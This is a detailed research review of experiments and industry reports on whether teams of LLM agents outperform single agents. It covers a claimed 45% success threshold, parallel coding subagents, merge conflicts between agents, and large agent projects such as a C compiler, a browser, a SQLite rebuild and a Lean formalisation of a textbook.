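The study's best-known claim is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from a regression, a formula with 20 fitted coefficients that predicts a configuration's success rate. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, set out the three terms that matter:

predicted success = … + 0.250 *S* + 0.040 *A* − 0.236 *S* × *A*

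Here *S* is the single agent's success rate and *A* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Raising *A* changes predicted success in proportion to 0.040 − 0.236 *S*, so it helps when *S* is below 0.17 and hurts when *S* is above it. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a single-agent success rate of about 45%.

The threshold depends on the last term, for which the evidence is weak. Results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 configurations provide much less information than 260 independent observations would. After a correction for this, the last term is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). Kim and colleagues cite the term for *S* alone, which remains significant (*p* = 0.004), as confirmation of the threshold, but that term only means that teams do well on the tasks where a single agent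 does well.

Chance can also produce such a threshold. Suppose a single agent and a team would both succeed half the time, and each attempts 20 tasks. The team will seem to help if the single agent happens to succeed on only eight, and to hurt if it happens to succeed on 12. Yang and Shi prove that comparing a gain with its own baseline creates a downward slope in this way even when ability has no effect. When teams and single agents are about equally good, the apparent threshold will lie near the average single-agent score, which was 45.5% across the six benchmarks.

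Chance is unlikely to explain all the differences between single agents and teams. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks alone and between 25% and 35% in teams, depending on the kind of team. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and between 30% and 55% in teams.

Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. They compared each single agent with the best of four teams, which favours teams when every score is uncertain. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead, the rule is right in 15 of the 18 pairings in the preprint's results table. It is right in all nine where the single agent scored 45% or more, but in only six of the nine where it scored less, so it is more reliable when it predicts that a team won't help. In simulations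 by Yang and Shi, a test of this size was right 74% of the time on average when ability mattered and 60% when it did not, so 94% probably overstates how well the rule would do elsewhere.

The preprints also describe a trade-off between tools and coordination, in which teams lose the most on tasks with many tools. The success rates don't show this clearly. The largest losses were on PlanCraft, which has few tools, while the peer-to-peer team gained slightly on Workbench, which has 16. In the first preprint's worked example, the formula gives the single agent a larger penalty than the hybrid team, which contradicts the preprint's stated conclusion.

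### Team sizes and roles

Teams in the main experiments had three agents, not counting the orchestrator. In the tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in peer-to-peer teams, and it gained little beyond five agents in teams with an orchestrator.

They fitted a formula for the number of turns a team of *n* agents takes:

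turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The paper concludes from this that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason once a team has more than three or four members. Flash's peak at seven agents doesn't fit that conclusion. The formula also averages over designs that use very different numbers of turns, since three independent agents took 11 and three peers took 26.

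Even if the formula is right, the conclusion applies only when adding agents leaves the total budget unchanged. It therefore gives little direct evidence about the parallelization exponent in forecasts, where each copy adds to the total effort.

Kim and colleagues also varied which agents in an orchestrator team used a strong model. On web browsing, strong subagents helped slightly more than a strong orchestrator. The team scored 19% with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and GPT-5 nano as the subagents, and 21% with the roles reversed. The same swap raised the score from 37% to 42% with two Claude models and from 18% to 23% with two Gemini models. Strong subagents did better in all three pairs, but by no more than five percentage points.

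### Narrower claims and newer models

The first preprint called its regression "the first universal equation for agentic systems". The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". In the first preprint, the regression explained 51% of the variation in success between configurations left out of the fit. It now explains 37%, or 41% with a different measure of model ability. The formula still picks the best form of organisation for 87% of left-out configurations, but only within benchmarks used to fit it. The revised preprint acknowledges that predicting success rates on a new benchmark is difficult.

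Kim and colleagues also tested the formula on three newer models, using BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The formula predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three models, but it didn't do best with any of them. The threshold matched the results better, since no single agent scored above 45% and the best team always outscored the single agent. GPT-5.2's gain of three points is too small to mean much, but the Gemini models' gains of 14 points are substantial. All three models have the same score on the general intelligence index that the study uses, yet their scores when working alone differ by up to 11 points. A model's score on the task is therefore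 a better guide than its general ability to whether a team will help.

### A test in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the threshold on a new kind of task, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent must follow a written policy while the customer supplies information bit by bit. The phone company's customers also change settings on a device. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

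The team consisted of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an agent that advised on policy. Token counts included everything the agents generated, including hidden reasoning, but not the text they read. The single agent had no token limit. The team's limit was four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's token use per conversation, so the team could use much more than one agent normally did.

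The team did worse in 12 of 13 combinations of model and company, and about equally well in the other. Averaged over 12 of these, it lost 28 percentage points. The ten combinations in which the single agent was clearly above 45% all showed the predicted loss. The three others test the threshold's more interesting prediction, that a team should help a weak agent:

| Model and company | One agent | Change with a limited team | Change with an unlimited team | Tokens used by the unlimited team |
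|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, phone company | 34.0% | −22.0 points | +0.7 points | 5.5 times as many |
| GPT-5 nano, phone company | 32.7% | −13.3 points | −10.0 points | 2.6 times as many |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | +2.7 points | +1.3 points | 2.7 times as many |

The only result that favoured the team was a ten-point gain by GPT-5 nano agents when GPT-4.1, rather than GPT-5.2, played the airline's customers. With so many comparisons, one such gain could easily be due to chance.

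The policy adviser also did little to prevent the mistakes it was meant to catch. The single agent wrongly changed the database in 55 of its 1,950 conversations and the team in 43 of its 1,950, a difference that could be due to chance. The team failed to make any of the required changes in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the single agent, and ran out of tokens in another 666. Conversations that ran out of tokens account for about three quarters of the average loss.

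These results come from one poorly equipped team, so they are weak evidence about teams in general. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool definitions, and the database agent exactly followed only a quarter of its orders to change data. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised that share to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix. They also removed the token limit only for the weak single agents in the table, so the heavy losses among stronger models might shrink with a larger budget. Their data are not enough to determine whether teams lose more as models improve.

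### Other comparisons with newer models

Other papers also bear on whether stronger models benefit less from teams. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared one agent with a pair in which a planner instructs an executor. The pair modestly helped weaker models, but the single agent remained competitive and consistently cost less per success. This fits the idea of a threshold. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) presents a mathematical theory in which teams help under some budgets and fail under others, but its main support is data from Kim and colleagues, so it does not independently replicate their results.

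The third, *WybeCoder* (2026), fits the threshold less well. Its agents write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, which gives them a reliable verifier. Dividing the work into subgoals was significantly better than working in sequence for Gemini 3, but worse for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four are strong models, so ability alone doesn't determine whether dividing the work helps.

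Experiments on questions that require no tools also disagree. On questions that require linking several facts, Tran and Kiela found that single agents matched or beat teams given the same number of reasoning tokens. They also found that token limits set through model providers' interfaces were unreliable, particularly for Gemini 2.5. Unreliable limits can exaggerate the gains from teams. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports best scores of 68.7% for majority voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a layered team of five models, with similar amounts of computation. The last result combines the effects of teamwork and of mixing models.

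Budget size may matter as much as the model. In *WybeCoder*, agents working in sequence were very efficient when the compute budget was small. On larger tasks involving sorting algorithms, the system that divided the work kept improving its files over hundreds of model calls, although the evidence is anecdotal.

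## Controlled experiments with parallel coding agents

Kim and colleagues found that teams gained nothing on software repair, but a repair usually changes a few lines in one place, which leaves little to divide. Writing a whole program can take hours and produce many files, so several agents could plausibly share the work. Their parts then have to fit together, which researchers can check by running tests on the combined program.

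### One agent or a main agent with subagents

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), Lyu, Yin and Zhang compared one agent with a main agent that could run up to 20 subagents at once. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. In ProgramBench, the agent has to recreate an existing program and can run the original on any input. In NL2Repo, it has to build a Python library from only a written description. Both benchmarks hide their tests, so the agent has to judge when its program is finished. The score is the share of hidden tests that the program passes.

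The instructions differed by one sentence, which allowed the main agent to delegate when useful. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the main agent delegated in every run and typically started seven to ten subagents.

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Minutes, one agent | Minutes, with subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 27 | 19 | 3.8 times as much |
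| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 39 | 40 | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 18 | 24 | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 61 | 52 | 2.6 times |

These gains of about one to five points are small compared with the variation between runs. Two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. About half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single program, on which the lone agent scored 13% and the team 88%. On NL2Repo, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is −3.3 to 8.4 points. The evidence that subagents help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they raised the score, averaged over two runs, on 22 of the 30 ProgramBench tasks.

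At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team. When the subagents ran on a cheaper, weaker model, the team still cost more than the single agent and scored lower on both benchmarks.

A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code gave similar results. Subagents raised the average on ten ProgramBench tasks from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost, but they did not help on ten NL2Repo tasks.

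Teams had a clear early lead only on NL2Repo, where the tests check each module separately. After five minutes, the team had passed 47% of the tests and the lone agent 17%. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until the main agent has written the file that connects the modules. On NL2Repo, the team took 10 minutes to reach 80% of the lone agent's final score, and the lone agent took 15. If a team of eight works 1.5 times as fast as one agent, the parallelization exponent λ is about 0.2, since 8^0.2 ≈ 1.5. This estimate is rough because the subagents may not have been busy the whole time, and a half-hour task leaves little chance to make up the time spent dividing it.

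### What the subagents contributed

Subagents helped more on hard programs. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points. Lyu and colleagues found evidence for three reasons for this gain. A single agent can get some of the same benefit without subagents.

The first is that lone agents checked too little before stopping. Lyu and colleagues read 17 of the lone-agent runs, and every one ended soon after a check had passed, although many hidden tests still failed. For example, the agents working on a database tool called skeema never connected to a working database.

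To encourage more checking, Lyu and colleagues added one sentence to a lone agent's instructions. It told the agent to try all of the reference program's commands and options first, record the results, and compare its own program with them before finishing. These are the results on atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases, with all costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices:

| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost | GPT-6.1 Sol | Cost |
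|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47% | $2.20 | 88% | $4.70 |
| One agent with the added sentence | 75% | $3.80 | 88% | $5.00 |
| Main agent with subagents | 77% | $31.00 | 90% | $11.70 |

With the older model, the sentence gave nearly the whole gain from subagents at an eighth of the cost. It could replace the subagents because they had done little except investigate the reference program. In one set of runs on the 30 random ProgramBench tasks, the main agents did almost all the programming, and only two of the 331 subagents they started wrote any code for the program. The newer model did better alone than the older one did with subagents.

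Atlas is a favourable example. Across the hard tasks, the sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 6.7 points on average, but the median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents. The sentence made little difference to the newer models. The number of checks doesn't fully explain the gains. On a typical task, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams compared their program with the reference program 17 times, and its lone agents did so 15 times. GPT-6.1 Sol's teams made 56 comparisons and its lone agents made 19, yet these teams gained less. The choice of what to compare probably mattered more than the number of comparisons.

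On one NL2Repo library, teams lost their advantage over lone agents when the agents could see some of the real tests. With 93 of the 461 tests visible, a lone agent passed 86.7% of the rest, and two teams passed 86.1% and 87.0%. Without those tests, lone agents averaged 71.5% and teams 82.0%.

Lyu and colleagues also ran experiments in which agents could not stop early. They chose three hard programs and told the agents to continue each time they stopped, for up to 20 hours. They also told the main agent to use subagents aggressively. GPT-5.6 Sol had these results:

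| Program | One agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| delta (shows differences between files) | 75.2% after 20 hours, $260 | 91.5% after 8.5 hours, $1,201 |
| lightningcss (compresses web style sheets) | 77.1% after 18.2 hours, $435 | 77.7% after 4 hours, $269 |
| solar (compiles the Solidity language) | 66.4% after 8.4 hours, $128 | 46.0% after 4 hours, $73 |

On delta, the team was still well ahead at equal cost, with 84.0% after spending $260.

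These long runs suggested that subagents also help because each starts with an empty conversation. Late in a run, a lone agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code. Lyu and colleagues tried clearing its conversation every three hours and letting it continue from the code it had written. In all six comparisons, agents with cleared conversations improved faster over the next hour, but in five of them the final scores were close. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on delta. After spending $153, two agents with cleared conversations had reached 92% and 89%, a team 90%, and an agent that kept its conversation 82.5%. After resuming, an agent with the old conversation spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes.

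Fresh starts did not close the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, which suggests that a third factor, the structure of the code, also matters. The lone agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files. Code in separate modules may be easier to extend, but this is only a correlation. On lightningcss, the lone agent also used a single file, yet it finished level with the team.

Modules can also fail to fit together. In another test, the main agent gave each of nine libraries for a Lua interpreter to a different subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to a record of the functions currently running, but no agent provided it. The missing record accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the lone agent's program passed. On solar, the main agent added a check that wrongly rejected a very common kind of line. It then ran 27 tests, all one-line programs that could not reveal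 the mistake. Two other teams on solar avoided most damage of this kind but still scored below the lone agent.

### Two, four and eight engineers

Lyu and colleagues let the main agent choose how many subagents to start, so their results don't show what happens as a team grows. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) varied the number of agents. In their system, a manager works out which parts of a project depend on others and assigns the parts to agents called engineers. Each engineer works in its own copy of the code, tests its changes, and merges them into the shared version. If the changes conflict with another engineer's, the engineer that submitted them has to resolve the conflict.

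They used two benchmarks. Commit0 asks for a Python library and supplies the tests, while PaperBench asks for code that reproduces a research paper.

| Model | Commit0, one agent | Commit0, four engineers | PaperBench, one agent | PaperBench, two engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 57.2% | 63.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 10.5% | 36.1% |

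The teams always scored higher, but they used more computation. On Commit0, the Sonnet team cost over four times as much as one agent and took more than twice as long. Geng and Neubig raised the lone agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 and found little improvement. But on PaperBench, Sonnet had used only 67 of its 100 steps on average, so a higher limit could not help much. This looks like the early stopping that Lyu and colleagues found. MiniMax scored zero on at least half of the papers when working alone, so much of its team's large gain came from avoiding complete failures.

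On Commit0, scores rose when the team grew from two engineers to four, but fell with eight. On PaperBench, using more than two engineers increased cost and time but improved the score little. The simpy library shows how a larger team can do worse. With four engineers, the manager gave each one different files, and the result passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, it assigned functions in the same file, `events.py`, to several engineers at once. Their competing versions were hard to combine, and the result passed 44.3% of the tests, compared with 77.9% for a single agent.

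That comparison uses single runs, whose results can vary widely. Two team runs on another library, minitorch, passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. In the better run, the manager assigned a file that many tests depended on, which never happened in the other run. The simpy result is therefore weak evidence that eight engineers are too many in general, but it does show that a team's useful size depends on how well the manager can divide the files.

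Giving each agent its own copy of the code also helped. When the Sonnet engineer agents shared one workspace and were told to avoid each other's files, their PaperBench score fell to 55.5%, slightly below that of a single agent.

### Pairs with separate requests

Programmers who share a codebase often send their agents separate requests, without a manager who knows the whole job. *CooperBench* (2026) tests this situation with 652 tasks from open-source projects. Each task assigns two agents features that can be built independently but may conflict. The agents can message each other while they work, and the researchers then merge the agents' code and test it.

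According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs, compared with one agent doing the same total work. Letting the agents message each other had almost no effect. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a merge conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section.

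*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that may not know about each other. Suppose one programmer asks for sorting that ignores capitalization and another asks for sorting in descending order. Each agent might rewrite the same line to satisfy only its own request. The paper calls such requests contradictory, although a single design can satisfy both. In its complementary tasks, the agents write two pieces of code that must work together, so they have to agree on details such as names and data formats.

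They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks, and three other models, each in two coding tools, on 155. These are the shares of tasks in which the final code satisfied both requests:

| Set-up | Opus, contradictory | Opus, complementary | Others, contradictory | Others, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
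| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| In parallel, knowing both requests, with messages | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

Most of the loss came from combining the work. When Opus could use the hidden tests while programming, one agent solved 98% of the contradictory tasks, but parallel agents that each had the tests for their own request solved only 38%. Having the agents work in turn recovered most of the loss for about the same number of tokens, because the second agent could build on the first one's code. But working in turn gives up any time that parallel work might save, and the last of a hundred agents would wait for the other 99.

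Agents usually sent messages before they started editing, but their partners read only about a fifth of the messages before their own first edit and never read about a third. Clear ownership of the disputed code seemed to help. Among the Opus pairs that knew both requests, those that agreed on an owner succeeded in 61% of contradictory tasks, compared with 29% for the others. Some pairs agreed that one agent would do both jobs.

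*CooperBench* told agents that they were teammates and should communicate, while Mediratta and colleagues started with separate requests, then added awareness of each other and messages step by step. They also used newer models, and the conversations seem to have improved. *CooperBench* had found many vague or inaccurate messages, but 88% of Opus's conversations about contradictory tasks in the newer study concerned the right piece of code, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. The agents still had trouble reading messages in time and acting on them. Because the tasks changed along with the models, comparing the two studies can't show whether pairs of agents have become better at working together overall.

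### How often changes conflict

Mediratta and colleagues kept only contradictory tasks that simple merging could not solve, so their results don't show how common conflicts are in practice. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, measured this in real projects. In data from December 2024 to July 2025, 79% of coding agents' pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same project.

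Xu and colleagues took one such pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two sets of changes. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products, though only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs came from different products. About 42% of the conflicts were over whole files, because one agent had deleted a file that the other edited, or both had created the same file with different contents.

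These rates leave out code that merges cleanly but doesn't work, so they understate the problems. But some of the pull requests may never have been accepted, in which case nobody needed to combine them. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of agents. Five pull requests form ten pairs, and if each pair had a 19.8% chance of conflict, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding any conflict would be only 11%.

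In the worst case, every agent edits the same file. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) simulated this with 2 to 32 scripted agents. With *n* agents there were *n* − 1 conflicts, because the first version merged cleanly and every later one conflicted with the code already merged. A system that warned agents about overlapping edits did not reduce the number of conflicts, because its warnings came after the edits.

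Scheduling reduced the conflicts to zero. Muku's planner starts with a list of the files that each task will change. It puts tasks with overlapping files in different batches and merges changes to an interface before the code that uses it. If the list is accurate and the agents follow the plan, file conflicts cannot occur. But tasks that all have to change the same file would run one after another, which removes the benefit of parallel work. In a small test, real agents avoided this by putting new code in separate files, and none of the five agents told to stay out of a file edited it.

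In another test, one agent changed an invoice amount from dollars to cents while a second wrote code that used the amount. The combined code never worked when the agents had no coordination or only a vague warning. With the planner, it worked in all 15 runs using Claude Opus 4.8 and in three of five using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The second agent also learned from the plan exactly what would change, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from scheduling.

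Muku wrote the lists of files by hand. Geng and Neubig's manager had to divide the work itself, and it assigned overlapping work to the eight engineers on simpy. Real projects need a planner that can divide work reliably.

### Team size and newer models

Lyu and colleagues conclude that subagents help less on hard tasks as models improve. On the 16 hard programs, the average gain from subagents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The drop came from five of the programs. On atlas and three others, the average gain fell from about 21 points to 3 because the newer model did much better alone. On quinn, a gain of 18 points became a loss of 28, mainly because one subagent's code made every connection wait 30 seconds. On the other 11 programs, the average gain rose from 3.4 points to 5.6.

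The gain also grew on the randomly drawn ProgramBench tasks, from 1.2 points to 4.7, though the median gain with GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.5 points. These teams improved on lone agents that already scored 79.5%, far above the 45% at which Kim and colleagues expected extra agents to stop helping. Both sets of results come from only one or two runs per task for most programs, so they don't establish a trend in either direction.

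The models' use of subagents changed more clearly. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol typically started 12 subagents, while the newer GPT-6.1 Sol started only four. On atlas and the three similar programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents contributed nothing to the final code, while GPT-6.1 Sol's wrote 42% to 72% of it. A better model may therefore need fewer subagents for checking but be able to delegate more of the programming.

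None of these experiments measures how performance changes across a full range of team sizes. Geng and Neubig tested only three sizes, with older models, and got the best results with two or four engineer agents. The results support the idea that the useful number of agents is limited by how many parts of a program they can work on without interfering with one another. That limit may be much higher in the large projects on which companies have used hundreds of agents.

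## Reports from projects with dozens to a thousand agents on one codebase

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and the coding-tool company Cursor published accounts of much larger teams. In each project, between 16 and 1,000 agents worked on one program or one mathematical proof for a few hours to two weeks. Most of these accounts come from companies describing their own products, and each covers only a few runs. They rarely compare the team with a single agent, so they are better evidence of what a large team can finish than of how much each agent adds.

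### Sixteen agents and one bug

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, which translates C code into processor instructions. The compiler had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents had no orchestrator and no internet access. Each worked in its own copy of the code and usually chose its own tasks, although Carlini gave a few agents special jobs such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

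An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same one, Git, the software that tracks changes to the code, forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, submitted the result and removed its text file. A script then started a new session with an empty context window. Merge conflicts were frequent, but according to Carlini the agents resolved them.

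This worked while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It failed when the compiler had to build the Linux kernel, which is one large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so they got no further than one agent would have.

Carlini responded with a new kind of test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and repeating the test with fewer of them narrowed it down. Because the test could locate errors, the agents could divide the work and fix different bugs in different files at the same time. The method needs a finished program to compare against, which most new software does not have.

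After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor. The project cost just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, but the programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. It also relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* that this reliance drew criticism.

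Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining faults but did not fully succeed, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large program. A better model would therefore probably have helped more than adding another agent to the sixteen already in use.

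### From shared locks to planners and workers

Cursor's first attempt with locks went much worse. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents of equal status that claimed tasks and recorded their progress in a single shared file. Some agents held a lock too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it, and others edited the file without a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting, which corresponds to a parallelization exponent of 0.23 to 0.37. Carlini's agents probably avoided this problem because each task had its own file, so agents claiming different tasks never had to wait for each other.

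Cursor then let agents read the shared file at any time, and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for hard problems, and work could go on for a long time without progress.

Separating planners from workers solved most of these problems. Planners study the code and create tasks, and they can start more planners for specific areas. A worker takes one task, completes it without consulting other workers, and submits its changes. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Lin's team also tried an integrator agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

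With this system, hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. Outsiders were sceptical at first because the project's automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison, a software developer, got the browser running and reported in a blog post that pages were legible and mostly correct, although Google's home page had unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them.

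Gloeckle and colleagues mention an accusation that the browser relied heavily on existing open-source projects. Willison thought its obvious display errors suggested that it did not simply wrap an existing rendering engine, the part of a browser that draws pages. Both may be right, since a browser can have its own rendering engine and still borrow other components. Lin later conceded that the browser was far from polished.

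### Rebuilding SQLite with old and new coordination

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin had agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, a task that Cursor's earlier system had struggled with. The agents had no internet access and could not see the original program, its code or its tests. Lin's team graded each rebuilt program on SQLite's own test suite, which contains millions of queries with known answers. Nobody had told the agents that the suite existed.

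Lin's team ran the old and new coordination systems with the same four combinations of models and the same amount of time, which makes this the closest to a controlled comparison among the large projects. After four hours, the new system's databases answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, and the old system's between 11% and 77%. One run of the old system, with Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker, did not reach four hours because the team paused it before the end of its second hour. All four runs of the new system later reached 100%.

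The two Grok 4.5 runs differed most:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages, each roughly one major component | 54 | 9 |

In the old run, 1,173 different agents edited the most contested file, and three of the packages duplicated the same part of the database. The old run made 68,000 commits, or saved changes, with about one conflict per commit. Its pace was roughly 70 times the new run's. If the new run kept up its early pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours and may have had as many as one conflict for every two commits. Unless it had well below 1,000 conflicts, most of the drop in conflicts came from making fewer changes rather than from making changes that fitted together better.

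The new system also wrote much smaller programs. With Fable 5 as the planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one wrote 9,908. Lines of code, including the browser's million, are therefore a poor measure of what a team has achieved.

Lin describes five ways in which large teams went wrong, and how Cursor dealt with each:

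| Problem | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain design | Two planners, unaware of each other, built the same thing in different ways | Planners make design decisions themselves and never let two parts of the team decide the same question |
| Contention between planners | Planners repeatedly reversed each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents that the code refers to, and another agent reconciles contradictions |
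| Merge conflicts | Workers overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own | A neutral agent resolves the conflict |
| Megafiles | Many agents each added a little to the same popular file | Workers flag the file, and the system blocks new changes while another agent splits it up |
| Ossification | Agents left core code alone even when it needed to change | An agent may change it and leave an explanation, which other agents find when their own code stops compiling |

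The neutral agent resembles the integrator that Cursor had removed from the browser project, when Lin still thought workers could handle conflicts themselves. Cursor also added several layers of review. Some reviewers saw a worker's whole record, and others saw only the code. Lin suspects these reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the results, but Cursor introduced all the changes together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered.

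The design also favoured the new system. Lin chose SQLite because the old system had done badly on it. Each system was apparently run only once with each combination of models. Lin had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol as well, but its agents went into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust the prompts, so the team used GPT-5.5 instead. The new system succeeded with all four combinations, but it may not do so with models it hasn't been tuned for.

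The comparison also lacked a properly graded single agent. Lin ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own, which seems to mean one model in every role, and graded those runs only informally. The experiment therefore measures how much better coordination helps, but not how much adding agents helps. Lin suspects that teams benefit less from working in parallel than from keeping each context window short, because a planner never has to read the details and a worker never has to keep track of the whole project. If so, a single agent could get part of the benefit by clearing its conversation regularly, as some of the lone agents tested by Lyu and colleagues did.

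The choice of models made little difference to quality but a large difference to cost. Using GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. Using Opus 4.8 as the planner and Composer 2.5 as the worker cost $1,339, including only $411 for the workers. Lin's explanation is that a strong planner settles the difficult questions, so a cheap worker only has to follow detailed instructions. Lyu and colleagues had found no such saving with weaker subagents. A cheap worker may need more attempts. When Fable 5 replaced Opus as the planner, the planner cost slightly less, but the workers used several times as many tokens, which made the whole run substantially more expensive.

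### A textbook in a week

Mathematical proofs can be checked more reliably than most software. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof, so an agent can rely on a lemma without rereading its proof. Gloeckle and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used agents to translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics into Lean. They started about 30,000 agents over a week, with hundreds working in parallel, all running Claude Opus 4.5.

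Sketcher agents wrote a chapter's definitions and theorems in Lean without proofs, and prover agents filled in the proofs. Two reviewers checked each proposed change, one for whether the mathematics matched the book and the other for the quality of the code. Approved changes went into a merge queue, which merged each one only if the whole project still compiled. Agents reported obstacles in a shared issue list, which maintainer agents worked through.

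The agents proved all 340 theorems and definitions that the researchers had set as targets, in about 130,000 lines of code. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the cost at $100,000, or about $300 per target, and think a team of human experts might have cost as much or more. People had a small but not negligible part in the work. They changed the prompts and the software a handful of times during the week, and sometimes stopped the run to have separate agents report on what was blocking progress.

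More than half of all input tokens went to agents that the researchers had to abandon, mainly because of technical faults early in the run. About 13,600 of the agents were reviewers, who don't normally propose changes, and only about one in five of the other 16,400 got a change accepted. Gloeckle and colleagues believe that better software could make the same work three to ten times cheaper without a better model.

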